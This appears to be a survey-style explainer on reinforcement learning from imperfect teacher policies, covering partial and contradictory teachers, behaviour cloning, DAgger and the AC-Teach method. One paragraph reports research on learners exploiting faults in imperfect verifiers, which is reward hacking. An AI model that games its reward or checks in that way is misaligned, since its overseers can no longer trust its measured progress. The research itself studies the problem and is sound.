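# Learning from imperfect supervisors in reinforcement learning: partial, contradictory and absent teacher policies

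## Learning from a teacher policy and from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward. In imitation learning, a related branch, the agent learns from the behaviour of someone or something that can already do the task, at least in part. Many practical methods combine the two. In these methods, a teacher policy (an existing rule for choosing actions) advises the learner during training, and the learner must then act without it. The teacher, which is seldom perfect, may be a hand-written controller, a planner, a human operator or another trained model.

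Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cube and place it at a marked spot on a table, and its engineers have written two controllers. One moves the gripper to the cube and grasps it, but does nothing after that. The other carries the cube to the target and drops it there, but is useful only once the gripper holds the cube. *AC-Teach* (Kurenkov, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem among others. According to a post by the Stanford AI Lab, an arm that picks between the controllers at random wavers between the cube and the target and completes neither step. A learner that used each controller at the right moment could finish the task, and with practice it might do better than the engineers' code.

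### States, rewards and values

At each time step t, the agent observes a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. In the cube task, the state is the positions of the gripper and the cube, and an action is a small movement or a change of grip. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. After each action, the agent receives a reward rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ) and moves to a new state. If the new state depends only on the current state and action, the process is a Markov decision process, the model that most of the theory assumes. The simplest reward for the cube task is 1 when the cube arrives at the target and 0 at every other step. A reward like this, which is 0 at almost every step, is called sparse.

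The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. (Analyses of tasks with a fixed number of steps, the horizon, often set γ to 1.) The value function V is the expected return from a state if the agent follows a given policy from there on. Its companion Q fixes the first action as well:

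V^π(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, then follow π]

Q^π(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a, then follow π]

The advantage of an action, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), measures how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers convenient numbers. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away is worth 0.86 today, and one that lies 17 steps away is worth 0.84. Suppose the arm's current policy needs 17 steps to deliver the cube, and one better-aimed movement now would cut that to 15:

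V = 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.843 and Q = 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.860

A = 0.860 − 0.843 = 0.017

The advantage is small but positive, so the learner should make that movement more often.

### Who acts during training

The learner does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them from experience, so it matters what chose the actions in that experience. The behaviour policy is the rule that decides which action the agent executes while it collects data. On-policy methods learn only from actions that the learner's current policy chose, while off-policy methods can learn from actions from any source, including human demonstrations.

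Q-learning, the best-known off-policy method, shows how this is possible. After action a in state s has led to reward r and a new state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ open to the learner in s′. Nothing in this expression depends on who chose a. A teacher could have chosen it, or a coin. Kurenkov and colleagues point out that a reinforcement learner that trains on its teachers' experience has to be off-policy for this reason. The freedom has a price. The data contain no information about actions that nobody tried, and with neural networks the training can become unstable, because each estimate serves as a target for other estimates and errors spread.

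Without a teacher, the behaviour policy is usually the learner's own policy plus some randomness. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. This rule fails when reward is sparse, because until the agent reaches the goal by chance, all its estimates are zero and it has no reason to prefer any action. Suppose a combination lock has 20 steps with two choices at each, and one wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. Random choices open it about once in a million attempts (2²⁰), and each further step doubles the number of attempts needed. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) restates a 1993 theorem that on some tasks, ε-greedy exploration from zero estimates needs a number of samples exponential in the horizon. Some algorithms avoid this by exploring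 where their estimates are most uncertain, but that uncertainty is hard to measure in a neural network that works from camera images.

Learning on physical robots is slow even for easy tasks. The Stanford AI Lab post cites experiments by Mahmood and colleagues in which a robot trained for hours to reach a point in free space and still performed worse than a script the experimenters had written.

### Acting for the learner, or setting it a standard

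Training can use a teacher in three ways. The learner can copy the teacher's actions, the teacher can act in the learner's place for part of the time, or the learner can use the teacher's value function as a baseline to beat.

The most direct remedy for slow exploration is to let the teacher act. Uchendu and colleagues have a "guide" policy control the first h steps of each episode and the learner control the rest. At first h covers nearly the whole episode, so the learner takes over close to the goal and has to learn only the final steps. Whenever the two policies together perform well enough, h is reduced, until the learner acts from the beginning. The obvious alternative, starting the learner as a copy of the teacher and improving it with reinforcement learning, works badly with value-based algorithms because the initially untrained value estimates produce bad updates that destroy the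 copied skill.

In one experiment, a simulated arm had to lift any object from a table, with a guide that had learned from recorded demonstrations. With 20 demonstrations, the jump-start method scored 0.91. The same underlying algorithm, QT-Opt, scored 0.00 with those demonstrations in its memory but no guide, and plain copying scored 0.19. With 20,000 demonstrations, all the methods scored 0.92 or more, so the guide made a large difference only when demonstrations were scarce.

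Uchendu and colleagues also prove that a guide can reduce the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial in the horizon. They assume that the guide visits the states an optimal policy would visit, up to a factor C in frequency, but it need not act well in them. The guarantee weakens in proportion to C. A guide that doesn't reach useful states can do harm. They note, for example, that a guide that stands still in a maze could make learning slower than random exploration would.

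Using the teacher as a baseline takes more explanation. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, let the learner run its own policy up to a random moment and then have a teacher finish the episode. The rewards after the switch are a sample of the teacher's value in the state where it took over. From many such samples the learner builds an estimate f of the teacher's value function, and it scores its own actions by their advantage over f:

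A^f(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[f(s′)] − f(s)

If this number is positive, taking action a and then handing over to the teacher is better than handing over now. A policy that always takes the action with the highest such advantage is at least as good as the teacher from every state, and it can be better. The learner needs to see the rewards, but not which actions the teacher takes.

### Copying, and the states that recordings miss

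A learner can copy a teacher without any reward. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, engineers record the teacher and use supervised learning to train the learner to predict the teacher's action in each recorded state. The learner does not need to explore, so training is stable and takes little compute.

Its weakness is that the recordings cover only the states that the teacher visits, while the learner must act in the states that it visits itself. If a clone of the pick controller drifts a centimetre off the usual path, no recording shows what to do from there, so its next movement is a guess and may carry the gripper further off. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on the extra cost. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with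 the teacher with probability ε in the states that the teacher visits. The clone's total cost can then exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε, because a mistake may come at any of the T steps and may spoil all the steps that follow. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the excess can be as much as 10, where the maximum total cost is 100.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, starts with a round of behaviour cloning. In every later round the learner acts, and each state it reaches is labelled with the action the teacher would have taken there. These pairs are added to the dataset, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. In early rounds the teacher may take some of the actions itself, so that the learner's mistakes do not fill the data with states that no competent policy would reach. At the end the engineers keep the policy that performed best in validation.

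If a learner disagrees with the teacher with probability ε in the states that it reaches itself, it incurs an extra cost of at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. When the teacher can recover within a step or two, u is small. With u = 2 and the same T and ε as before, the extra cost is at most 0.2. If the arm has knocked the cube off the table, no teacher can recover, so u may be as large as T and the advantage over cloning disappears. DAgger finds a policy of this quality, up to a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, but it needs a teacher who is available throughout training. On-policy distillation, in which one language model acts and another scores the result, follows the same pattern.

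The benefit of querying the teacher is less clear than these bounds suggest. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that part of the gap came from how earlier work trained and analysed the clones. They assume that the learner's model can represent the teacher exactly, and they train it with the logarithmic loss, which penalises low probability on the teacher's action. For a deterministic teacher and one policy shared across all time steps, the clone's shortfall in reward then grows only linearly with the horizon, and no interactive method can improve on that without further assumptions. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall as a share of the achievable reward did not grow as episodes got longer.

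A small model that learns from a large one usually cannot represent its teacher's policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) proves that interaction helps such learners. A learner that can query the teacher in the states it visits needs only a model that can express the teacher's value function, which is often simpler than the teacher's policy. No method that uses only recordings of the teacher can succeed in general under that condition. In the experiments, the teacher was a network 64 units wide and the learners were narrower. The paper's algorithm, OVI, beat both cloning and DAgger, by the widest margin when the learner was much smaller than the teacher. Weak learners therefore seem to be a stronger reason than long tasks to keep a teacher available for queries.

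### A reward that does not come from the teacher

Cloning and DAgger both measure success by agreement with the teacher. Ross and colleagues say that the true cost of the task may be unknown, and that the learner minimises its disagreement with the expert instead. This does little harm when the teacher is good. But suppose the pick controller closes the gripper too early whenever the cube lies at the left edge of the table. A learner that makes the same mistake has zero error, while one that waits and picks up the cube counts as wrong. More queries do not help, because the controller returns the same bad action every time.

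A reward for delivering the cube changes this. Episodes that follow the controller at the left edge end with a reward of 0, and some that depart from it end with 1. This is an independent reward, meaning that it does not come from the teachers and can therefore show that their advice is bad. It also lets a learner surpass its teacher deliberately, since the reward shows which departures succeeded.

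Viano and colleagues classify the possible settings by what the learner observes. In interactive imitation, it sees the expert's actions but no reward. In reinforcement learning with expert advice, it sees both. Between these are methods with value feedback, in which the learner observes how much return the expert would earn after a given action. This feedback is an independent check on the expert only if it is measured from actual rewards, because the expert's own estimate of its return can be as wrong as its actions.

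For language models, the clearest independent rewards come from mathematics and programming. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the standard form, in which the reward is 1 if the model's answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise, or is computed by a symbolic checker or a suite of unit tests. In many other kinds of work, an exact reference answer does not exist or is not enough to judge the model's answer. The same person or model may then both give the advice and judge it.

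A reward can also be a teacher's advice in another form. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses a task-solving program to pick an action at each step and rewards the learner for choosing the same action or an equivalent one. This gives the learner feedback at every step, whereas an outcome reward gives it only once, at the end. The method needs a reliable solver because the solver's errors make the reward wrong too.

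An independent reward can still be inaccurate. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a test bed of access-control rules with 124,416 possible situations, few enough to compute the true reward exactly. They trained models against verifiers with seven kinds of realistic fault, such as an out-of-date rule book or a language model as judge, and also scored every attempt with the exact verifier. Outside such a test bed, nobody measures how far the verifier is from the true objective, so a rising reward may mean that the learner is improving or that it is exploiting a fault in the verifier.

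## The ways a teacher, or a set of teachers, can fall short

An independent reward can show that a teacher's advice led to a bad result, but engineers also need to know what kind of fault the teacher has, because the remedies differ. A controller that is useful in half the states should act in those states. Averaging over repeated answers can correct a teacher that errs at random, but not one that repeats the same mistake. Kurenkov and colleagues formally define three properties, which they call partial, sufficient and contradictory. Read literally, the definitions classify some teachers in odd ways, as a small example can show.

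### A corridor with two teachers

The definitions start with deterministic problems, where taking action a in state s always leads to the same next state, s′ = T(s, a). An agent that reaches the goal stays there and receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, while all other states give a reward of 0. A policy that needs n steps to reach the goal has value γⁿ/(1 − γ), and one that never reaches it has value 0. So a policy has a higher value in one state than in another exactly when it reaches the goal in fewer steps from the first state.

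An example is a corridor with states 0 to 6 and the goal at 6. With γ = 0.9, a state n steps from the goal has value 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, after dividing all values by 9 to give round numbers. Teacher A is good in the first half of the corridor and teacher B in the second, much like the controllers that pick up and place the cube.

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's action | right | right | right | stay | left | left | – |
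| B's action | stay | left | left | right | right | right | – |
| Value of the best policy, V* | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Value of following A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.11 |
| Value of following B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

### Partial teachers

A teacher π is partial if there is a non-empty set of states S′, smaller than the whole state space, such that

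V*(T(s, π(s))) > V*(s) for every s in S′.

A teacher is partial if its actions move the agent closer to the goal in some region of the state space. Teacher A does this in states 0 to 2 and teacher B in states 3 to 5, so both are partial.

The definition places no condition on the states outside S′. A perfect teacher, which moves right everywhere, therefore counts as partial, and so does one that moves right in state 0 and left everywhere else. The same paper informally describes a partial teacher as one that may recommend useful actions only in part of the state space. That description excludes the perfect teacher and is closer to how people use the word "partial".

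For problems that involve chance, Kurenkov and colleagues replace the value of the next state with its expected value. With this change, even a teacher that chooses left or right by coin toss counts as partial. From state 3 it reaches state 4 or state 2 with equal probability, and the average of their values is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.729 = 0.8145, just above the 0.81 of state 3. The same happens all along the corridor, because a step forward raises a discounted value by more than a step back lowers it. Discounting for the step the agent has used lowers the average to 0.733, which is less than the value of state 3.

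A yes-or-no definition also doesn't show how good the advice is. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) gives each demonstrator a continuous level of expertise that varies with the state. It models the demonstrator's actions as a blend of the optimal policy and a uniformly random one. If one person is skilled at washing dishes and another at vacuuming, the learner can then learn each task from the person who does it well.

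### Sufficient teachers

A teacher π is sufficient if V^π(s₀) > 0 for at least one possible start state s₀. A set of teachers is sufficient if this holds for some policy that picks one of the teachers in each state, so the agent can reach the goal by following the teachers alone. If no way of switching between teachers reaches the goal, the set is insufficient, and the learner has to discover part of the solution itself.

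Suppose every episode starts in state 0. Teacher A moves to state 3 and stops, while teacher B never leaves state 0, so neither is sufficient alone. An agent that follows A in states 0 to 2 and B from state 3 onwards reaches the goal in six steps, so the two teachers together are sufficient.

Sufficiency is a weak condition, however. If one episode in a thousand began in state 3, B alone would be sufficient even though it would fail in the other 999. The same condition applies in the stochastic version, where any non-zero chance of success is enough. The coin-tossing teacher is then sufficient on its own, and so is random guessing at the 20-step combination lock, which works about once in a million attempts. An engineer could make almost any insufficient set sufficient by adding a teacher that acts at random, without making the task noticeably easier.

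The Stanford AI Lab post uses "insufficient" differently, for sets of teachers that leave some states without useful advice. By that test, B alone is insufficient wherever the episodes start, because it gives no useful advice in states 0 to 2. The formal test is whether switching could ever solve the task. The post's test is often more practical for a learner, because it identifies the states where the learner must work out the action for itself.

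### Contradictory teachers

Teacher π₂ contradicts teacher π₁ if there is a state s in which

V^π₁(T(s, π₂(s))) < V^π₁(s).

Teacher A contradicts teacher B when a single action by A leaves the agent further from the goal under B's policy. This happens in state 4, where A moves the agent to state 3 and the value of following B drops from 0.90 to 0.81. A's action in state 5 also lowers the value of following B.

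B does not contradict A, even though B moves left in states 1 and 2, undoing A's progress. Following A never leads to the goal, so A's value is already zero in every state where B acts, and no action can lower it. The same is true of many partial teachers. If the only reward is for delivering the cube, the pick controller's value is zero because it never delivers anything, so the place controller cannot contradict it. Yet the Stanford AI Lab's own example of contradictory advice is an arm that wavers between those two controllers. Measuring lost progress with V* would count B's moves in states 1 and 2 as contradictions, but the learner does not know V*.

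Two good teachers can also contradict each other. Suppose an agent starts opposite the goal on a ring of eight positions. One teacher always goes clockwise and the other anticlockwise, and each needs four steps. After one clockwise step, the clockwise teacher needs three more but the anticlockwise teacher needs five. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between them at every step takes 16 steps on average. Human demonstrators can conflict in a similar way. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (2022), two people fit a round nut onto a peg using very different movements, and a policy retrained on both sets of data performs worse.

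Teachers may also give opposite advice because they are experts in different tasks. In *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one model to play several browser games from screenshots, with a separate teacher for each game. The player steers towards nearby shapes to land on them in NS-Shaft, but away from them in Cubefield to avoid a crash. The situations look alike, so the learner gets conflicting advice about which way to steer. This can cause negative transfer, where the learner improves more slowly or ends up worse than it would without a teacher.

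A learner can do poorly with several teachers even when they rarely contradict each other. *Open-MOPD* (2026) investigated a language model that had learned poorly from three specialists, in mathematics, code and following instructions. All three scored every token (a word or part of a word) that the learner produced. Only 0.62% of tokens passed the threshold for strong conflict, at which one specialist gives the token about 2.7 times the probability that another gives it, so contradiction probably did not cause the poor learning.

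The stochastic definition of contradiction can also label a teacher contradictory when it makes success more likely, because a state's value combines the chance of reaching the goal with the speed of getting there. In the corridor's units, a certain arrival in five steps is worth 0.656, while an 80% chance of arriving in two steps is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A teacher that moved the agent from the faster, riskier route to the certain one would therefore count as contradictory.

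### What random switching costs

Suppose a coin decides at every step of the corridor which teacher acts, and let hₖ be the expected number of steps from state k to state k + 1. In state 0, A moves right and B stays, so h₀ = 2. In state 1 the agent moves right half the time, and otherwise it falls back to state 0 and has to cover both steps again:

h₁ = 1 + ½(h₀ + h₁), which gives h₁ = 2 + h₀ = 4.

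By the same reasoning, h₂ = 6, so the first half takes 12 steps. The second half repeats the pattern, since A stays and B moves right in state 3, and takes another 12 steps. The total is 24 steps, compared with 6 for an agent that switches once at the right place.

If each half has n states, an agent that switches teachers at the right time takes 2n steps, while one that chooses between them at random at every step takes 2n(n + 1) on average. For n = 50, that is 100 steps against 5,100. An agent with no teachers that tossed a coin between left and right would need 2n(2n + 1) on average, or 10,100. Choosing at random between two teachers who together know the whole route therefore only about halves the number of steps needed with no teachers.

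Keeping the same teacher for several steps helps up to a point. If the coin decides only every third step, the agent needs on average two draws to get A in state 0 and two more to get B in state 3, or 12 steps in all. For blocks of m steps, with m at least 3, the expected total is 3m + 3. At m = 7 the agent is back at 24 steps, and if it keeps one teacher for the whole episode it never arrives. The Stanford AI Lab post describes the same failure on the robot, where an arm that stuck with the pick controller grasped the cube and then did little else. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) found in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* that persistence also helps without teachers. Repeating each randomly chosen action for a random length of time improved exploration on a large set of tasks. But no fixed duration suits every state, so AC-Teach reconsiders its choice at each step and switches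 only when it is confident of a gain.

### Noise, systematic error and hidden information

The three definitions concern where a teacher's actions lead. They do not distinguish between the reasons a teacher may be wrong, which determine whether more data will help.

A noisy teacher usually gives good advice but sometimes errs at random. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) model it as a good expert with probability 1 − η and a source of noise with probability η. The harm depends on which wrong actions the teacher recommends. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) tested a harsh case, where a teacher that erred recommended the action it rated worst, in a grid world whose goal moved every ten episodes. Learning failed if the teachers were correct, or available, less than 60% of the time. The experiment used accuracies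 20 percentage points apart, so the true accuracy threshold may be anywhere between 40% and 60%. In the corridor, a teacher that is right with probability p and otherwise steps backwards gains 2p − 1 states per step on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. This suggests that the threshold should be near the middle of that range.

Teachers' errors often depend on the situation, most clearly when they compare two recorded attempts instead of recommending actions. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) separates a stochastic teacher, who errs mainly on close comparisons, from a mistaken one, who is equally likely to get easy and hard comparisons wrong. *B-Pref* (2021) also simulates a short-sighted teacher, who gives too much weight to the end of a clip. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) ties errors to features of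 the attempts, such as how similar they are. In most of its settings, a method with no filter for bad labels could outperform a leading method that had one, because such filters look for random errors and these followed a pattern.

Systematic error is the extreme case, in which the teacher makes the same mistake every time. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, calculate its effect exactly for linear regression. If a learner fits d coefficients to n labels from a teacher, its expected squared error in predicting the true signal is

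B + τ²d/(n − d − 1),

where τ² is the variance of the teacher's random noise and B comes from its systematic error. Take d = 10, τ² = 1 and B = 0.05. With 111 labels the error is 0.15, with 1,011 it is 0.06, and no amount of data brings it below 0.05. A learner that trains on real outcomes has no such floor. If the outcomes have a noise variance of 4, its error is 0.40 with 111 examples and 0.04 with 1,011. The biased teacher is the better source up to 611 examples and the worse one after that.

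The learner's agreement with the teacher does not reveal B. Sudjianto and Burakov also trained models on 231,521 credit card complaints to predict which would end in a payment to the customer. A learner trained on a teacher's probabilities had the same decision cost as the teacher, while one trained on the actual outcomes had a cost 8% lower. Agreement between teachers is also weak evidence that they are right. In *The Consensus Paradox* by Mesto and Cruz (2026), four expert teachers guided an agent whose goal kept changing. The voting method that produced the most agreement succeeded 32.3% of the time, compared with 34.5% for choosing a teacher at random. The difference is small, but the agreement did not help, because the vote amplified outdated expertise.

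Finally, a teacher's advice may be correct but depend on privileged information, which the teacher can see and the learner cannot. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, give the example of a corridor with the goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The learner cannot see that far, so the best it can do by copying is to average the teacher's advice, which means going left or right at random until an end comes into view. It would do better to pick a direction and keep to it, but the teacher never demonstrates a search. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, point out that the imitation loss cannot reach zero when the teacher acts differently in two states that look identical to the learner.

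Noise also keeps that loss above zero, but an engineer can distinguish it from privileged information by querying the teacher twice in the same full state. A noisy teacher will sometimes give a different action the second time, whereas a deterministic teacher with privileged information will not. A teacher with a systematic error also gives the same action each time, and the learner may copy it perfectly, so the engineer can detect the error only by checking real results.

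| Flaw | Symptom | Signal that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial teacher | Progress stops at the same stage whenever this teacher stays in control | Estimates of the value of its actions, state by state |
| Insufficient set | No way of switching between the teachers reaches the goal | Independent reward for actions that no teacher proposes |
| Contradictory teachers | The agent goes back and forth, or a copy of both teachers does worse than a copy of one | A drop in one teacher's value after another acts, or all the teachers' scores for the same state |
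| Random noise | The teacher gives different answers in the same state | Repeated queries |
| Systematic error | None, as long as agreement with the teacher is the measure of success | Independent reward or real outcomes |
| Privileged information | Imitation loss levels off above zero, and the learner acts at random where the teacher is decisive | A model that sees only the learner's observations cannot predict the teacher's action, though the teacher is consistent |

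## AC-Teach: choosing among partial and contradictory teachers step by step

A partial teacher's actions help in only some states, so the learner needs to know how good each proposed action is in the current state. At every training step, AC-Teach collects one proposed action from the learner and one from each teacher, uses reward to estimate the return that would follow each action, and executes one of them.

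The method builds on DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions such as the movements of a gripper. DDPG trains two neural networks. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s. The actor, which is the learner's policy, maps each state to one action, and training shifts it towards actions with higher estimated returns. Both networks learn from a replay buffer of past steps. In ordinary DDPG the actor chooses every action in the buffer, with some random noise added, whereas in AC-Teach the teachers choose many of them.

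### How one action is chosen

The critic takes only the state and an action as input, so its estimate doesn't depend on which policy produced the action. For example, when the gripper has just closed on the cube, the pick controller outputs no useful movement, the place controller outputs a lift, and the half-trained learner outputs something else. The critic evaluates all three actions in the same way. Kurenkov and colleagues point out that one critic can therefore evaluate actions from a large set of teachers, or from a set that changes during training. Most earlier methods modelled each teacher separately.

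If the agent always executes the action with the highest estimated value, it may never correct an early error. Suppose the teacher's action has an estimated value of 0.5, while the learner's action has an estimated value of 0.2 but a true value of 0.9. The agent always executes the teacher's action, so it never collects the experience that would correct the 0.2. *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh, 2023) describes this problem for a similar method in which a critic chooses between a learner and a single teacher.

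AC-Teach avoids the trap with Thompson sampling, which draws at random from the current beliefs about value and picks the option that is best under that draw. The draws come from dropout, which switches off a random subset of the critic's units. Each subset gives a slightly different critic, and the differences between their estimates measure uncertainty. At every step AC-Teach draws one such critic and takes the proposed action with the highest estimated value as the candidate. If the estimates in the example have a standard deviation of 0.2 across draws, the learner's action becomes the candidate about one time in seven.

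AC-Teach does not always execute the candidate. If it comes from a different policy than the one that acted in the previous step, AC-Teach compares the candidate with what the previous policy proposes now. It draws 50 samples of the critic, fits a normal distribution to each action's values, and calculates the probability p that the candidate's value is higher. The agent switches only if

p ≥ β · ψᵗ,

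where t is the number of steps since the last switch. The constant β sets the reluctance to switch, and ψ makes that reluctance fade. With β = 0.9 and ψ = 0.95, for example, the threshold starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.54 after ten steps. Kurenkov and colleagues used β = 0.6 and ψ = 0.99 in most experiments. These values also give 0.54 after ten steps, but from a much lower start, and the threshold then declines slowly, to 0.36 after 50 steps.

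With these settings, the agent keeps each policy for about 20 steps at the start of training, because an untrained critic can't reliably rank the proposals. This leaves p close to 0.5, and the threshold takes 19 steps to fall below that. Twenty steps may be long enough for the pick controller to reach the cube. Once the critic has learned that lifting is valuable after a grasp, p rises well above 0.6 when the cube is grasped, and the place controller can take over at once.

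Commitment also reduces the exploration that Thompson sampling provides. A candidate can score highest in a single draw even when the critic as a whole rates it lower than the current policy. If p is 0.4, the current policy stays in control for about 40 steps before such a candidate can replace it.

### Training the critic on the teachers' help

Like Q-learning, DDPG moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), but a′ is the action the learner would take in s′. When teachers have supplied most of the data, that action may be unlike any in the buffer, in which case its estimated value is an extrapolation and may be wrong.

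AC-Teach instead takes a′ from the behaviour policy, whose actions are more likely to be in the buffer. Kurenkov and colleagues saw more stable learning with this change. They hypothesise that the critic gains some of the stability of on-policy methods because it helps choose the actions it later trains on.

The change also means that the critic now predicts the return from an action if the teachers remain available afterwards. Early in training, a grasp can have a high value because the place controller can finish the job, even though the learner cannot. This helps the learner discover the grasp. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same benefit in Hu and colleagues' method, where value spreads back from states that the teacher can reach before the learner can. But the critic's estimate may be too high for a learner that will have to act alone.

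A single critic may also estimate the value of several policies poorly. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *On the Value of Myopic Behavior in Policy Reuse*, object that methods of this kind usually train the value function for the learner's policy, which biases its estimates for the others. Their method trains a network with a separate output for each policy. The output for a teacher estimates the return over roughly the next h steps if that teacher chooses every action, and the policy with the highest estimate then acts for h steps. AC-Teach trains its critic on the behaviour policy, so the objection only partly applies. But it rates a single action from each teacher and may then stay with the chosen teacher for 20 steps. It can therefore overrate a teacher whose next action is good but whose later ones are useless.

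### Tasks and baselines

Kurenkov and colleagues tested AC-Teach on three simulated tasks.

| Task | Goal | Partial teachers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path following | Move a point to the four corners of a square, in an order that changes each episode | One for each corner | 1 for each corner, at most 4 |
| Pick and place | Pick up a cube and put it at a fixed spot on the table | Pick; place | Minus the distance from cube to target, at every step |
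| Hook sweep | Use a hook to move a cube that the arm cannot reach | Grasp the hook; position it; sweep inwards; sweep outwards | Minus the distance from cube to target, at every step |

In hook sweep, the cube has to move towards the robot in half the episodes and away from it in the other half, so the learner must also work out which sweep applies. The teachers act even when their actions don't suit the current state. According to the project page, *Actor Critic with Teacher Ensembles*, the place controller moves to the target and opens the gripper whether or not it holds the cube.

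The two robot tasks use a dense reward that changes as soon as the cube moves, so the critic can start to learn long before the arm completes the task. The experiments therefore don't show how well AC-Teach would work on a robot rewarded only for delivering the cube.

For each task there was also a full teacher, a program that picks the right partial teacher in every state. Unless an experiment called for exact teachers, Kurenkov and colleagues added Gaussian noise to all the teachers' actions. They ran every method with five random seeds and compared AC-Teach with four baselines:

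- Bayesian DDPG without teachers, which uses the same dropout critic.
- DDPG with teachers and an ordinary critic, which gives one estimate for each action and no measure of uncertainty.
- Bayesian DDPG with a behaviour policy that picks the learner or a teacher uniformly at random at each step.
- Bayesian DDPG with a separate deep Q-network (DQN) that learns which policy should act, an approach that Xie and colleagues had used with a single teacher.

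### Results with sufficient teachers

With a full set of noisy partial teachers, AC-Teach learned faster than all four baselines and reached a higher final return on all three tasks. In pick and place, it even outperformed the full teacher without noise, which was close to optimal. The Stanford AI Lab post shows that the learner grasped the cube and slid it across the table, whereas its teacher, the place controller, lifts the cube and carries it in an arc.

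When path following had a single full teacher, several baselines did almost as well as AC-Teach, but the gap was wide when the learner had to combine four partial teachers. One would expect AC-Teach to help in that case, because it was built to choose among teachers.

On path following, the DQN baseline's behaviour policy rarely did better than the teachers, and by the end of training it used only the teachers. The learner's performance then fell sharply when it had to act alone. AC-Teach gave the learner control more and more often, until it used the learner almost exclusively, so the learner trained on the results of its own actions before the teachers were removed.

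Surprisingly, in pick and place, AC-Teach and the next-best baseline both did better with noisy teachers than with exact ones, and better with two partial teachers than with one full teacher. Kurenkov and colleagues suggest that flawed teachers give more varied advice, so the buffer contains a wider range of actions and the critic has to extrapolate less.

This is plausible, because an exact controller always takes the same action in a given state, so the critic learns little about the alternatives. But they did not test the explanation separately, and it seems to conflict with another of their arguments. They say the change to the critic's target made no difference in pick and place because random starting positions already make the data varied enough there. Both explanations could be true if random positions vary the states while noise varies the actions. One way to test this would be to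 keep the teachers exact and add the same noise to every action just before the robot executes it.

### When no teacher can do part of the task

The harder test removed the place controller, leaving the learner with only a noisy pick controller. None of the baselines learned the task. AC-Teach performed almost as well as the noisy full teacher, although it had to learn by itself how to bring the cube to the target.

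The results on the other tasks were similar. In path following, AC-Teach learned to visit all four corners whether it had teachers for three corners, two or one. In hook sweep, it still succeeded when a randomly chosen teacher was removed.

The distance reward probably helps here. Once the pick controller has put the cube in the gripper, any movement towards the target raises the reward immediately, so the learner doesn't have to find the target by chance. The missing part of path following is also easy to explore, since a point can move freely in any direction. A stricter test would be a task whose missing part needs a long, exact sequence of actions.

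### Random, contradictory and adversarial teachers

To test how much useless advice AC-Teach could tolerate, Kurenkov and colleagues kept the noisy pick-and-place controllers and added one, two or four teachers that always proposed random actions. The learner's performance declined as the number of random teachers grew, but it stayed above the baselines, and AC-Teach still benefited somewhat from the teachers.

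The decline makes sense if the critic cannot yet distinguish good proposals from bad ones. With the learner and two controllers also proposing actions, one random teacher makes a quarter of the proposals random, and four make 57% random. When a random teacher is chosen, the commitment rule may keep it in control for many steps of aimless movement. Extra random teachers did not reduce performance in path following, where a wasted step does little harm, whereas an arm that moves at random can push the cube away.

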